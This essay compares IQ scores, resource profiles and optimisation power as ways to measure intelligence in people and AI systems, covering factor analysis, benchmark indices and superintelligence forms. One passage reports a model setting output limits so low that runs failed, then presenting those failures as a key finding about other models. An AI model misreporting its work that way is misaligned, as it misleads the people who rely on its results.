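# Measuring intelligence as separate features, and whether they predict optimisation power

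## What are IQ, cognitive features and optimisation power?

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a test score that places a person relative to a reference population, on a scale where the mean is 100 and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 15. It combines performance on several tasks into one number. Some writers on artificial intelligence would rather describe a mind or machine by a profile, which lists separate capacities, or features, without an overall score. These features include how much the system can store and how fast it takes one step after another. Other writers care less about what is inside the system than about how far it can push the world towards some goal, which they call its optimisation power. The question that connects these ideas is whether we could predict how well a system would achieve its goals if we knew features such as its memory, speed, parallelism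 and bandwidth.

### How an IQ score is made

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is one of the most popular IQ tests for adults. Its fifth edition, the WAIS-5, came out in 2024. According to Pearson's *WAIS-5 overview brochure*, measuring a full-scale IQ takes seven subtests and about 45 minutes. The tasks vary widely. For example, the examinee explains what words mean, copies patterns with blocks, and fills in symbols under a time limit. To find out what counts as a good score, the publisher first gave the test to a reference sample of 2,020 people, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 by the numbers* (2025).

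Pearson's *WAIS-5 Score Report with Demographically Referenced Scores* (2026) gives the example of a 70-year-old woman who earned 38 points on Vocabulary and 39 on Coding, the symbol task. These raw scores are not comparable because the subtests differ in length and difficulty. The scorer converts each one into a scaled score by comparing it with the scores of people of about the same age. A scaled score of 10 is the middle of the age group, while 7 and 13 fall at the 16th and 84th percentiles. Her 38 on Vocabulary becomes a 14, and her 39 on Coding becomes a 7. Her seven scaled scores are 11, 14, 6, 11, 7, 8 and 7, which add up to 64. The scorer then finds where a total of 64 falls in the reference population and converts that position to the IQ scale, which gives her an IQ of 94, at the 34th percentile.

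An IQ is therefore a rank with no unit, and an IQ of 120 does not mean 20% more of anything than an IQ of 100. It also depends on the comparison group. The same report compares her raw scores with those of people aged 20 to 34. Against that group, the same answers would give her seven scaled scores a total of 54 instead of 64.

A single IQ score can also conceal large differences between a person's abilities. Besides the IQ, the WAIS-5 has five index scores on the same scale, and hers are 114 for verbal comprehension, 95 for fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), 84 for processing speed, 82 for working memory and 79 for visual-spatial tasks. At most 2% of people at her overall level have a 35-point gap between their verbal and visual-spatial scores. Someone who knew only her slightly below-average IQ of 94 would underestimate her vocabulary and overestimate her skill with block patterns.

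### Factor analysis and the general factor

Adding up such different tasks would make little sense if the scores had nothing to do with each other. In fact they go together. The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 in children's performance at school. Three of his subjects are enough to show the pattern:

| | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
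| English | 0.67 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1 |
| *Correlation with one common factor* | *0.84* | *0.80* | *0.80* |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of marks have a perfect positive linear relationship, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two sets have in common, so the correlation of 0.67 between French and English means that they share about 45% of their variation.

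Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining many correlations by a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. Suppose that each mark is the sum of one quantity shared by all the subjects and another specific to that subject. Then the correlation between any two subjects equals the product of their correlations with the shared quantity. For the three subjects above, this gives three equations with three unknowns, and the bottom row of the table shows the solution. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.80 gives the 0.64 between English and mathematics, and multiplying 0.84 by 0.80 gives the 0.67 between French and either of the others. If this account is right, among children with equal amounts of the shared quantity, a good mark in French would not make a good mark in English more likely.

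The fit is no evidence for a single factor, because three equations in three unknowns will usually have a solution whether or not the account is true. With four or more tests, the correlations can be inconsistent with a single factor, and in larger sets they were, because tests with similar content correlate more strongly than one common factor allows. Psychologists now mostly use a hierarchy, with individual tests at the bottom, domains such as memory, reasoning and speed in the middle, and the general factor, or *g*, at the top. *g* is the statistical dimension that captures what all the tests share.

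These ideas rest on the positive manifold, the finding that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across a population. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, describe how the psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 studies from the 20th century and found positive correlations in every one. A general component, *g*, accounted for around 40% of the differences between people. The choice of tests matters less than one might expect, since two quite different batteries yield *g* factors that rank people in much the same order. However, *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence across two meta-analyses, points to many published tables in which some correlations are low, zero or even negative. It suggests dropping the items responsible from later versions of a test. That may be sensible test design,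 but it also makes the pattern look more consistent than it was.

Researchers have not settled what causes the correlations. *g* describes differences between people, so nobody could find it by examining one person alone. For this reason, the entry *General intelligence* on LessWrong, a forum for writing about rationality and AI, distinguishes *g* from general intelligence in the sense that interests AI researchers, which is the capacity that lets humans but not chimpanzees learn a huge variety of skills that evolution never built in. The entry draws a comparison with early aviation, in which someone trying to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay up at all and would learn little from a "Fly-Q" that ranked individual pigeons.

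### Five features

A profile starts from the system and needs no population. The five features that matter most here are these:

| Feature | What it is | Everyday example | Computer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | How much information a system retains over the long term | The words a person knows | The capacity of a hard disk |
| Working memory | How much information a system can hold and manipulate during a task | The digits someone can keep in mind while reversing their order | The data a program can keep in RAM while it runs |
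| Serial speed | How many steps per second a system completes when each step needs the result of the one before | How quickly someone gets through a long division | How quickly a processor runs a chain of dependent instructions |
| Parallelism | How many steps a system can carry out at the same time | The number of open checkouts in a supermarket | The thousands of multiplications a graphics chip performs at once |
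| Bandwidth | How much information per second moves between parts of a system, between systems, or between a system and the world | How many words a minute a person can read | How many megabits per second a network cable carries |

Most of these quantities have units, such as bytes or steps per second, and a true zero, so in principle one could compare a person with a machine, or a machine with its successor, without a reference sample. They also seem to be separable, meaning that one can change while the others stay the same. For example, ten clerks can finish ten long divisions in the time one clerk needs for one, but each division still takes just as long.

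Psychologists use some of the same words for scores on tasks, such as "working memory" and "processing speed" on the WAIS-5. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes a way to score AI systems against a well-educated adult, follows this usage and treats speed as the ability to perform simple cognitive tasks quickly. This differs from a processor's clock rate, because a machine with a fast clock can still be slow at a simple task if its program is inefficient.

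### How a language model works

Many of the AI systems that people now want to measure are language models, which produce text by predicting it. Training adjusts a model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, until the predictions are good, and these numbers hold whatever the model retains from training. The model reads and writes in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. To produce the next token, it runs the text so far, up to a limit called the context window, through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer before. The last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again. A standard model uses the same number of layers for every token, so a hard problem gets no more successive steps per token than an easy one, but the model can write more tokens. "Reasoning" systems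 do this by writing out a chain of thought before the final answer, and every token of it becomes input for the tokens that follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes substantial gains from this on hard mathematics, coding and science. It includes results for one model, s1, whose scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions rose as it got more computation per answer.

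This description roughly gives the profile, with parameters as storage, the context window as working memory, and layers and tokens as serial steps. Each of these matches needs some qualification.

### Optimisation power

Optimisation power is how far a process pushes outcomes up a preference ordering, a ranking of possible outcomes from worse to better. The baseline is what would have happened if the process had not acted, so a process has more power when it hits a smaller and less likely target.

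This form of the idea comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Optimization* (2008) illustrates it with a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the possible arrangements of the car's atoms would be a vehicle of any kind. Even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always stop it working. The designers found one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that work, although not the best one, since faster and safer cars are possible. Planning has the same structure, as a chess player has many legal moves and few winning ones. A follow-up essay, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), expresses the smallness of such a fraction as a number of bits. The definition doesn't require a mind, so natural selection is an optimisation process too.

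*Optimization* also contains an early version of the dispute about features. Yudkowsky recalls hearing a senior AI researcher suggest that one might quantify an AI system's intelligence by its RAM, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He replies with a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained that people counted lines of code as output when they should count them as resources used. Memory and processing power are likewise resources that a system uses. If anything, Yudkowsky argues, one should measure the optimisation power and divide it by the resources used, so that of two systems with equal results, the one with less hardware counts as more intelligent.

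That seems right about what the word "intelligence" should mean, but it does not settle whether resources predict results. A resource that gets used up can still be an excellent predictor, as fuel is for distance driven. Richard Kennaway, a reader, raises a stronger objection in a comment under MinibearRex's 2012 repost of *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he says that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold cannot make it intelligent. But if two copies of the same chess program play each other, the one with ten times as long to think will usually win. Speed clearly helps a system that already has a method for turning steps into better choices. The calculator has no such method, and we could not tell that from its clock rate.

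### Resources, abilities and results

People apply the word "intelligence" to the *resources* a system has, the *abilities* it shows on tests and the *results* it achieves. The five features are resources, an IQ summarises abilities, and optimisation power concerns results. Definitions of intelligence differ partly in which of these they pick. Deary and colleagues quote one, "rapid and accurate problem solving", which is about ability. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes two from AI researchers. For Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is mostly about results. Ray Kurzweil's definition is about making the best use of limited resources, including time, so it relates results to resources.

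In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) distinguish fairly well between IQ, cognitive features and optimisation power. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, lists ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and would score an AI system on each by the percentage of a human sample that it outperforms. They define the faculties by what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so, which makes the result a profile of abilities. They leave speed off the list and recommend measuring it across all the faculties, because how fast a system solves a problem depends partly on its thinking strategies, which are cognitive, and partly on its hardware and network connection, which are not. They also stress that their tests cannot replace trying a system out on the work it is meant to do.

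Predicting optimisation power from cognitive features takes two steps, from resources to abilities and from abilities to results, and the prediction can fail at either. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, illustrates the problem with the first step, since it examined hundreds of millions of moves per second but could only play chess. A century of human data on the second step shows that the strength of the link varies a great deal with the result. Deary and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.8 between intelligence scores at about age 11 and national exam results at 16. The correlations with job performance are moderate, and those with mortality are typically between 0.15 and 0.2, which accounts for at most 4% of the variation.

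Results also depend on a system's tools and surroundings. Burnell and colleagues would test an AI system together with its built-in tools, and they acknowledge the odd consequence that, by the same logic, a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator. A reader of *Optimization* had made a similar point about people. Given a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, he might manage to build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island he could probably build only a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that this is why he speaks of optimisation *processes* and not just optimisers. Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, and no single engineer's abilities would account for it.

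## Does one IQ-style score make sense for an AI system?

A single score ranks language models fairly well if they are built in similar ways, so a buyer could use it to judge which of two such models is more capable. A forecaster who wants to know how much better this year's models are than last year's needs a scale on which equal gaps mean equal differences. The sizes of the gaps depend heavily on how someone chose to calculate the score. For systems built on different principles, even the ranking means little.

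### IQ tests for machines

An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so the scale has a practical upper limit. If scores followed the bell curve exactly, about one person in 8 billion would reach 195, or roughly one person alive today, and fewer than one in 70 billion would reach 200. The formula still produces numbers beyond that point, but they no longer rank anyone against other people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, about 424 standard deviations above the human mean, and remarks that we would have no idea what it could actually do.

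A score within the human range has a reference group, but it may not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and that this doesn't establish human-level general intelligence. IQ tests are informative about people only because studies have found that people who are good at the puzzles tend to have many other skills too. We can't assume that the same skills go together in a machine.

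Human tests are also designed around human limits. Repeating a list of digits backwards is hard for people because they can hold only a few digits in mind. A language model has the whole list in its context window, so a perfect score would not mean the same thing for the model as for a person.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran into this problem when they adapted three psychological tests for language models. In one test, the player opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that has not held it before. People have to remember which boxes they have already opened. The models keep nothing between turns, so the researchers gave them the full history of moves at every turn, which removed the memory part of the test. The 11 human participants scored 0.98 out of 1 when they got the history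 too, so remembering had been most of the difficulty for people.

Several models had the same history available and still scored near zero on the harder version with images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the images. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember, while models struggle to manipulate information they already have. That may be right for some of the models, but GPT-5's main trouble was probably with reading the images, because the text added no information about the boxes that the images didn't already show. Under either explanation, a person and a model with equal scores on this test could have quite different weaknesses.

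The problems in a reasoning test should also be new to whoever takes it. Psychologists use Raven's Progressive Matrices, grids of patterns with one piece missing, to measure fluid intelligence because solving them takes little prior knowledge. A language model may have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles with their solutions. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that enough training data can produce skill at a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme) without any general ability to reason. Haznitrama and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using a program to generate 200 new Raven-style puzzles in text. A model could not have memorised the answers, but it could still have had far more practice with this type of puzzle than any person.

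### What an average leaves out

Suppose a test has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. One system solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, and another solves half of each, so both score 50%. The first system would score 100% on a new test with only easy tasks and 0% on one with only hard tasks, while the second would score 50% on both. Someone who knew only their original scores could not have predicted these differences.

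Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, treat a system's expected success as a function of task difficulty. Two systems can have the same average success but very different curves. For example, one might fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They propose looking at the shape of the curve, particularly how tightly a system's successes cluster along the difficulty scale. A system that reliably solves everything up to some level and then declines counts as more general than one whose successes are scattered.

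This is an improvement on the plain average, but it needs an order of difficulty that holds for every system, which may not exist. People solve about 81% of the image version of Raven's matrices, but in a small pilot by Haznitrama and colleagues, nine people solved only 43% to 44% of the text puzzles. The models did better on text than on images. Across the three tests, only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, struggled with the same conditions as people, and they matched people about as closely as people match each other. For the other eight, the correlation was near zero or negative. A model's successes might therefore look scattered on a human scale of difficulty even if they are quite orderly on the model's own scale.

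The leading models of autumn 2026 also have similar overall scores but different strengths. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 overall, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 on mathematics, a record at the time. On software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so Fable 5.1 would have been the better choice for writing a program, despite its lower overall score.

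### How the Epoch Capabilities Index sets its scale

The index deserves a closer look because it is one of the most careful attempts at a single score, and because it shows where the size of a gap comes from. Raw benchmark scores cannot simply be averaged across models, since nobody runs every model on every benchmark and some benchmarks are far harder than others. Epoch therefore uses item response theory, a method that also underlies modern IQ tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1, follows this equation:

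score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models. If α is large, a small gain in capability moves a model from a low score to a high one. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts the difference between capability and difficulty into a score, which is 50% when the two are equal.

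One can also use the equation to estimate capabilities from scores. Suppose α is 1 and two models score 88% and 27% on the same benchmark. The logistic curve reaches 88% when *C* − *D* is about 2, because σ(2) = 1 / (1 + 0.135) ≈ 0.88, and 27% when *C* − *D* is about −1. The first model is therefore about 3 units more capable. Real data contain many models and benchmarks, so a computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the scores.

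The logistic curve stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. Going from 27% to 50% takes about one unit of capability, and so does going from 95% to 98%. This spacing comes from the choice of curve, and other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data about as well. It could still be sensible, since the last few questions on a test are often the hardest. The table below shows the gaps between four imaginary models, which score 27%, 50%, 88% and 98% on one benchmark, under three different curves. In each row, the gap between the two weakest models counts as 1.

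| Curve | From 27% to 50% | From 50% to 88% | From 88% to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Cumulative bell curve | 1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Asymmetric curve (complementary log-log) | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

If these were four successive models from one company, the latest improvement would be almost twice as large as the first on the logistic curve, but smaller than the first on the asymmetric curve, which rises slowly from 0% and approaches 100% abruptly. We couldn't find out which is right by measuring the models, because all three rows describe the same scores. The models are in the same order in every row, since each curve always rises with capability.

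The effect is milder with many benchmarks than in this example, because a model near the ceiling of one benchmark will usually be in the middle range of another. A different curve would change the distance between two neighbouring models more than the overall picture. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' ranks (1, 2, 3 and so on), so it contains little information beyond their order, at least as far as a straight-line comparison can detect.

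A more serious worry is that people design benchmarks to suit the models of the day. A benchmark on which every current model scores 0% or 100% is useless, so designers aim for the range in between. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, small improvements would produce large jumps in score, and careless use of the scores could make the slowdown look like steady progress. The equation can in principle correct for this, because α captures how narrow a benchmark's range is, but only if every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its difficulty and α. Real benchmarks fit that curve to varying degrees. Without this assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

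The scale's zero and unit are also arbitrary. Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then at 150 after changing the scale. Scores can also differ between publications. Fable 5.1 has 164 in Lee's comparison, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 166 in October, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A two-point difference is harmless on a graph that covers several years, but it matters when comparing the leading models, which are often only two points apart.

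IQ has the same weakness. The test's makers fit the scores to a bell curve, and nobody has shown that the step from 85 to 100 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 130 to 145. This matters little when a school or a doctor only wants to know how someone ranks against others. It would matter more in a claim that AI capability is growing exponentially, because that claim depends on the sizes of the steps.

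Some single scores do have meaningful intervals. In chess, one can assign each player a strength such that doubling it doubles the odds of winning against any given opponent. Elo ratings are a rescaled version of these strengths. This works because being good at chess more or less means being likely to win. The same isn't true of most other work. A model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 programming contests has 999 to 1 odds of winning, but it would be strange to call it 999 times as good at programming. It may make only slightly fewer mistakes, in contests where a single mistake is enough to lose.

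### Do AI benchmarks have a general factor?

The strongest argument for a single score is Spearman's finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If scores are correlated in this way, a total loses less information than one might expect, and it hardly matters which tests go into it. Several researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

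David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published an early large analysis in 2024. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that they examined 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance in the scores. They preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence. It resembled what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and they found little evidence of a separate ability to solve new kinds of problem.

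Haznitrama and colleagues later analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. A standard test for the number of factors supported just one, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76. Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half of the scores were missing. His main analysis used five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and PhD-level science. Only 19 models had scores on all five.

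| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance on the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, original scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, adjusted for release date | 19 | 5 | 77% |

These figures are all higher than the roughly 40% typical for people. They are not strictly comparable, because the analyses used different methods and tests, and with only five benchmarks the first component would account for at least 20% of the variation even if the scores were uncorrelated. Still, differences between language models appear to lie along one main dimension more than differences between people do.

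Part of the reason is that newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so a sample that mixes them will show strong correlations. The same would happen if a psychologist tested five-year-olds together with adults. Krakauer corrected for this by estimating the score expected on each benchmark from a model's release date, then analysing how far each model fell above or below it. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, although their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. So models that beat the score expected for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on the others.

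This adjustment leaves other explanations open. Nearly all language models use a similar architecture and learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Companies with larger budgets can use more computation and better data, which improve scores on most benchmarks at once. Developers also know the popular benchmarks and work to improve their scores on them. Any of these could produce a general factor even if the models had nothing that should be called general intelligence. Psychologists are also unsure what causes *g* in people, but people do not usually grow up being trained for a particular test.

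Krakauer also asks whether the factor has weakened over time. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among the four most recent models. His explanation is that developers at first improved their models mainly by making them larger, which helped with everything, but reasoning models later improved more in mathematics and science than in tasks that mostly require recall.

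That account is plausible and agrees with the different strengths of Astra and Fable 5.1, but it rests on only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would take at least a third of the variance whatever the models were like. Replacing a single model could also change the result a great deal. Krakauer says that the data cannot confirm a second factor. When he added the models one by one, the first component stayed above 90% of the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues, with a much larger sample, also found support for only one factor.

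His evidence for specialisation beneath the general factor needs similar care. After he removed the first component, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. The first component weighted all five benchmarks almost equally, and removing such a component forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, so the negative average is not evidence that models trade one ability for another. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with PhD-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. So there may be two groups of skills under the general factor, much as psychologists find domains such as memory and reasoning under *g*.

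### Does the factor extend to systems built differently?

Defenders of intelligence as one broad faculty often compare it to physical strength. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, so the word "strength" is useful despite exceptions. Intelligence seems to work similarly. Scores on the mathematics and verbal sections of the SAT, the American university entrance test, correlate at about 0.72. The history of language models seems to support this view too. As developers gave them more data and computation, mostly without building a separate module for each subject, the models improved at law, programming and chemistry together.

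Critics have answered with an imaginary "football quotient", the sum of a player's scores for skills such as dribbling, shooting and heading. It would be a decent measure of footballing ability and might even predict who would do well at basketball. Suppose the test also has a written part about the rules. Among people, the written and physical scores would probably correlate, since those who play a lot pick up the rules. GPT-4 would have done very well on the written part but could not have taken the physical one. A trained monkey might play passably but would fail the written part. The quotient works for people because they have similar bodies and learn football in similar ways.

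Whether a general factor appears can depend on which systems are in the sample. Suppose four language models take a knowledge quiz and a chess test, and score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on both. The two tests correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the variation in their scores. Now add a chess engine that scores 0 on the quiz and 100 at chess. The correlation across the five systems is exactly zero, so there is no longer a general factor, even though the language models' scores haven't changed.

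All the factor analyses above used only language models, so we cannot use them to work out how a chess engine, a self-driving car or a program that predicts protein shapes would fit in. Most of these systems could not attempt the benchmarks. We therefore can't compare the intelligence of a self-driving car and a language model the way we compare two people's IQs.

Defenders of a single score can reasonably reply that the football argument was most persuasive when language models handled only text, and that developers have since brought images, tools and long tasks into the same kind of system. If one architecture does more and more of the work, the systems people want to compare will become more alike, and a common factor might cover most of them. The amount of computation behind a system could then play a role like *g*'s, since it affects everything the system does.

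So far the factor does not seem to extend smoothly even to images. Haznitrama and colleagues compared ten models' results on their three psychological tests with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. The overall results correlated strongly with the benchmark average (0.86), but results on the image version of Raven's matrices barely did (0.09). In people, Raven's matrices are a classic test of fluid intelligence, so one would expect them to be among the better guides to general ability. The result is a reason to doubt that they measure the same thing in machines as in people. But with at most ten models, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.7, and a larger sample could overturn the result.

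Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the single scale on more fundamental grounds. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence in terms of achieving goals in environments, and there are a great many possible goals and environments. To get one number, someone has to divide these into types, decide how much each type counts and combine the results. One such model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about equally plausible, would give a very different figure. In their own "nonlinear model", intelligence varies along a huge number of dimensions, which can't be reduced to one without making arbitrary choices.

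They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes in others that few people would make. If so, one absurd mistake does not prove that a system is stupid. People fall for optical illusions, and a creature immune to them might find this just as absurd. An excellent result on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, also does not prove that a system is generally capable.

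If one system beats another on every test, it will have the higher total under any positive weights. The choice of weights can change their order only when each system is better at something. The more strongly the tests correlate, the rarer and smaller such reversals will be. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this by saying that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. Their argument is therefore strongest for mixed groups of systems, or for people and machines together, and weakest for a series of similar language models.

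I would add that weights can be arbitrary in general and perfectly reasonable for a purpose.

A company that needs software has good reason to give software engineering most of the weight in an AI system's total score. The total would then be a good guide to how well the system meets the company's needs, but it would not measure intelligence as such.

### Index scores and real work

Epoch AI has, in effect, tested its own index by giving models its staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders used the criteria they would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. The two models were also close on the index, so the single score reflected how they compared on these tasks.

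According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected every one of those pieces of work or sent it back for revision. When Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. In general, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those that called for judgement. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to mark, which may be why their scores give too favourable a picture.

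*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two newer models and four others. All six also fell short of the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, even the two at the top of the index.

The index is still useful for comparing models, but no score on it marks the point at which work becomes good enough to use. The October tasks also left out some work that models can already do. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try.

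Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test abstract reasoning, with their standing on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. A model that did better on the puzzles was not necessarily the one people preferred. But popularity is an imperfect measure of quality, so the mismatch may not be due only to flaws in the puzzles.

Even the best models have uneven abilities. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. In his experience, it often works at an expert's level but still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. He finds these weaknesses harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models.

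Vision is one of the models' clearer weaknesses. In the game with the hidden token, people's scores did not differ significantly between text and images. The models did worse with images, and their results were often unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro scored perfectly on the easier image version but averaged 0.79 on the harder one. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easier version, with a standard deviation of 0.38 across three identical runs.

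*HumanSightBench* (2026) covers a wider range of visual tasks that are easy for people and hard for models, from reading text in a picture to visual tracking. It has 2,876 short questions and excludes ambiguous ones so that a wrong answer is more likely to reflect poor perception than a misunderstanding of the question. The models showed consistent weaknesses.

A total score can easily hide a weakness of this kind. Suppose an index averages ten tests with equal weight, and only one involves images. A model that improves from 40% to 90% on the image test gains five points overall. A model that improves by about five and a half points on each of the other nine tests gains the same amount without getting any better at interpreting images. Only the first improvement would be much use to someone who needs a system to read X-rays or check building plans.

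## Which features have been proposed, and are they separable?

Some writers replace the total score with a list of a system's resources, such as its memory and the speed of its parts. Others list abilities, such as reasoning or recall, and score the system on tests of each. Both kinds of list include "memory" and "speed", but the words often mean different things in the two kinds.

### Lists of resources

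The shortest list of resources, which a researcher proposed to Yudkowsky at a 2006 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), is processing power, memory and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky replied that an agent is less intelligent if it needs more of these to do the same task.

The reply depends on the words "the same task". Comparing the resources that agents use to reach the same result measures their efficiency. The researcher's list is about capacity, meaning the resources a system has available. Capacity matters when the method stays fixed and the task can grow. For example, a route planner with twice the memory can handle a larger map, and nobody would call it less intelligent for that.

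Efficiency alone would be a poor measure of intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that it would rank a rock above him, because an agent with no computing power and no preferences would meet its goals without using any resources and so count as maximally intelligent.

Capacity and efficiency can improve at very different rates. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) cites a report by US presidential advisers on a production-planning benchmark, where performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000. Tracking only cycles per second would have missed most of the improvement. This is a single benchmark, and the advisers may well have picked it because it was striking. Still, a list of resources needs to be accompanied by a description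 of the method that uses them, and there is no unit for measuring methods.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a longer list, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. He lists five hardware advantages of machines over brains: faster computing elements, faster signals between them, more elements, more storage, and a mixed group that includes reliability, lifespan and extra sensors. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles per second. The processor's rate is ten million times higher, but a neuron firing and a processor cycle are different kinds of step, so a machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times as fast.

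He adds five software advantages. Programs are easier to edit and copy than brains. The copies can share a goal and swap memories as files, and programmers can add new modules for subjects such as engineering, much as people have dedicated brain areas for vision. These advantages concern how easily a mind can acquire resources or make better use of them, and none of them is a quantity.

Sotala had covered much of the same material two years earlier, and he wrote explicitly about optimisation power. He distinguishes it from intelligence because it also depends on things outside the mind, such as allies and the ability to obtain more resources. His hardware advantages are serial power, parallel power and memory. He also lists better algorithms, new mental modules, motivation that doesn't fade, copying, cooperation, communication, the transfer of skills, and freedom from human biases. But he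 points out that nearly all of these depend on how fast hardware improves, how easy it is to modify a digital mind, or both. If so, these advantages would tend to increase together, and the list contains far fewer independent features than entries.

Bostrom also divides superintelligence into three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises as follows:

- A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster.
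- A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at work that divides into parts.
- A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at the things they can do.

The guide compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones. Speed corresponds to serial speed. The collective form corresponds to parallelism, together with the bandwidth between members and how they organise themselves. Quality has no counterpart among the resources, and the guide says it isn't obvious how to multiply it by a given factor. The number of computing elements is not a substitute for quality, since human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzees' but only a fifth of the size of sperm whales'.

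Bostrom argues that the three forms are good at different tasks, but that each could eventually lead to the others. For example, a fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one. This seems right for a mind that is already good at design, but a very fast mouse would probably never design a better mind. So even in the long run, speed can replace quality only above some minimum level of quality.

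### Lists of abilities

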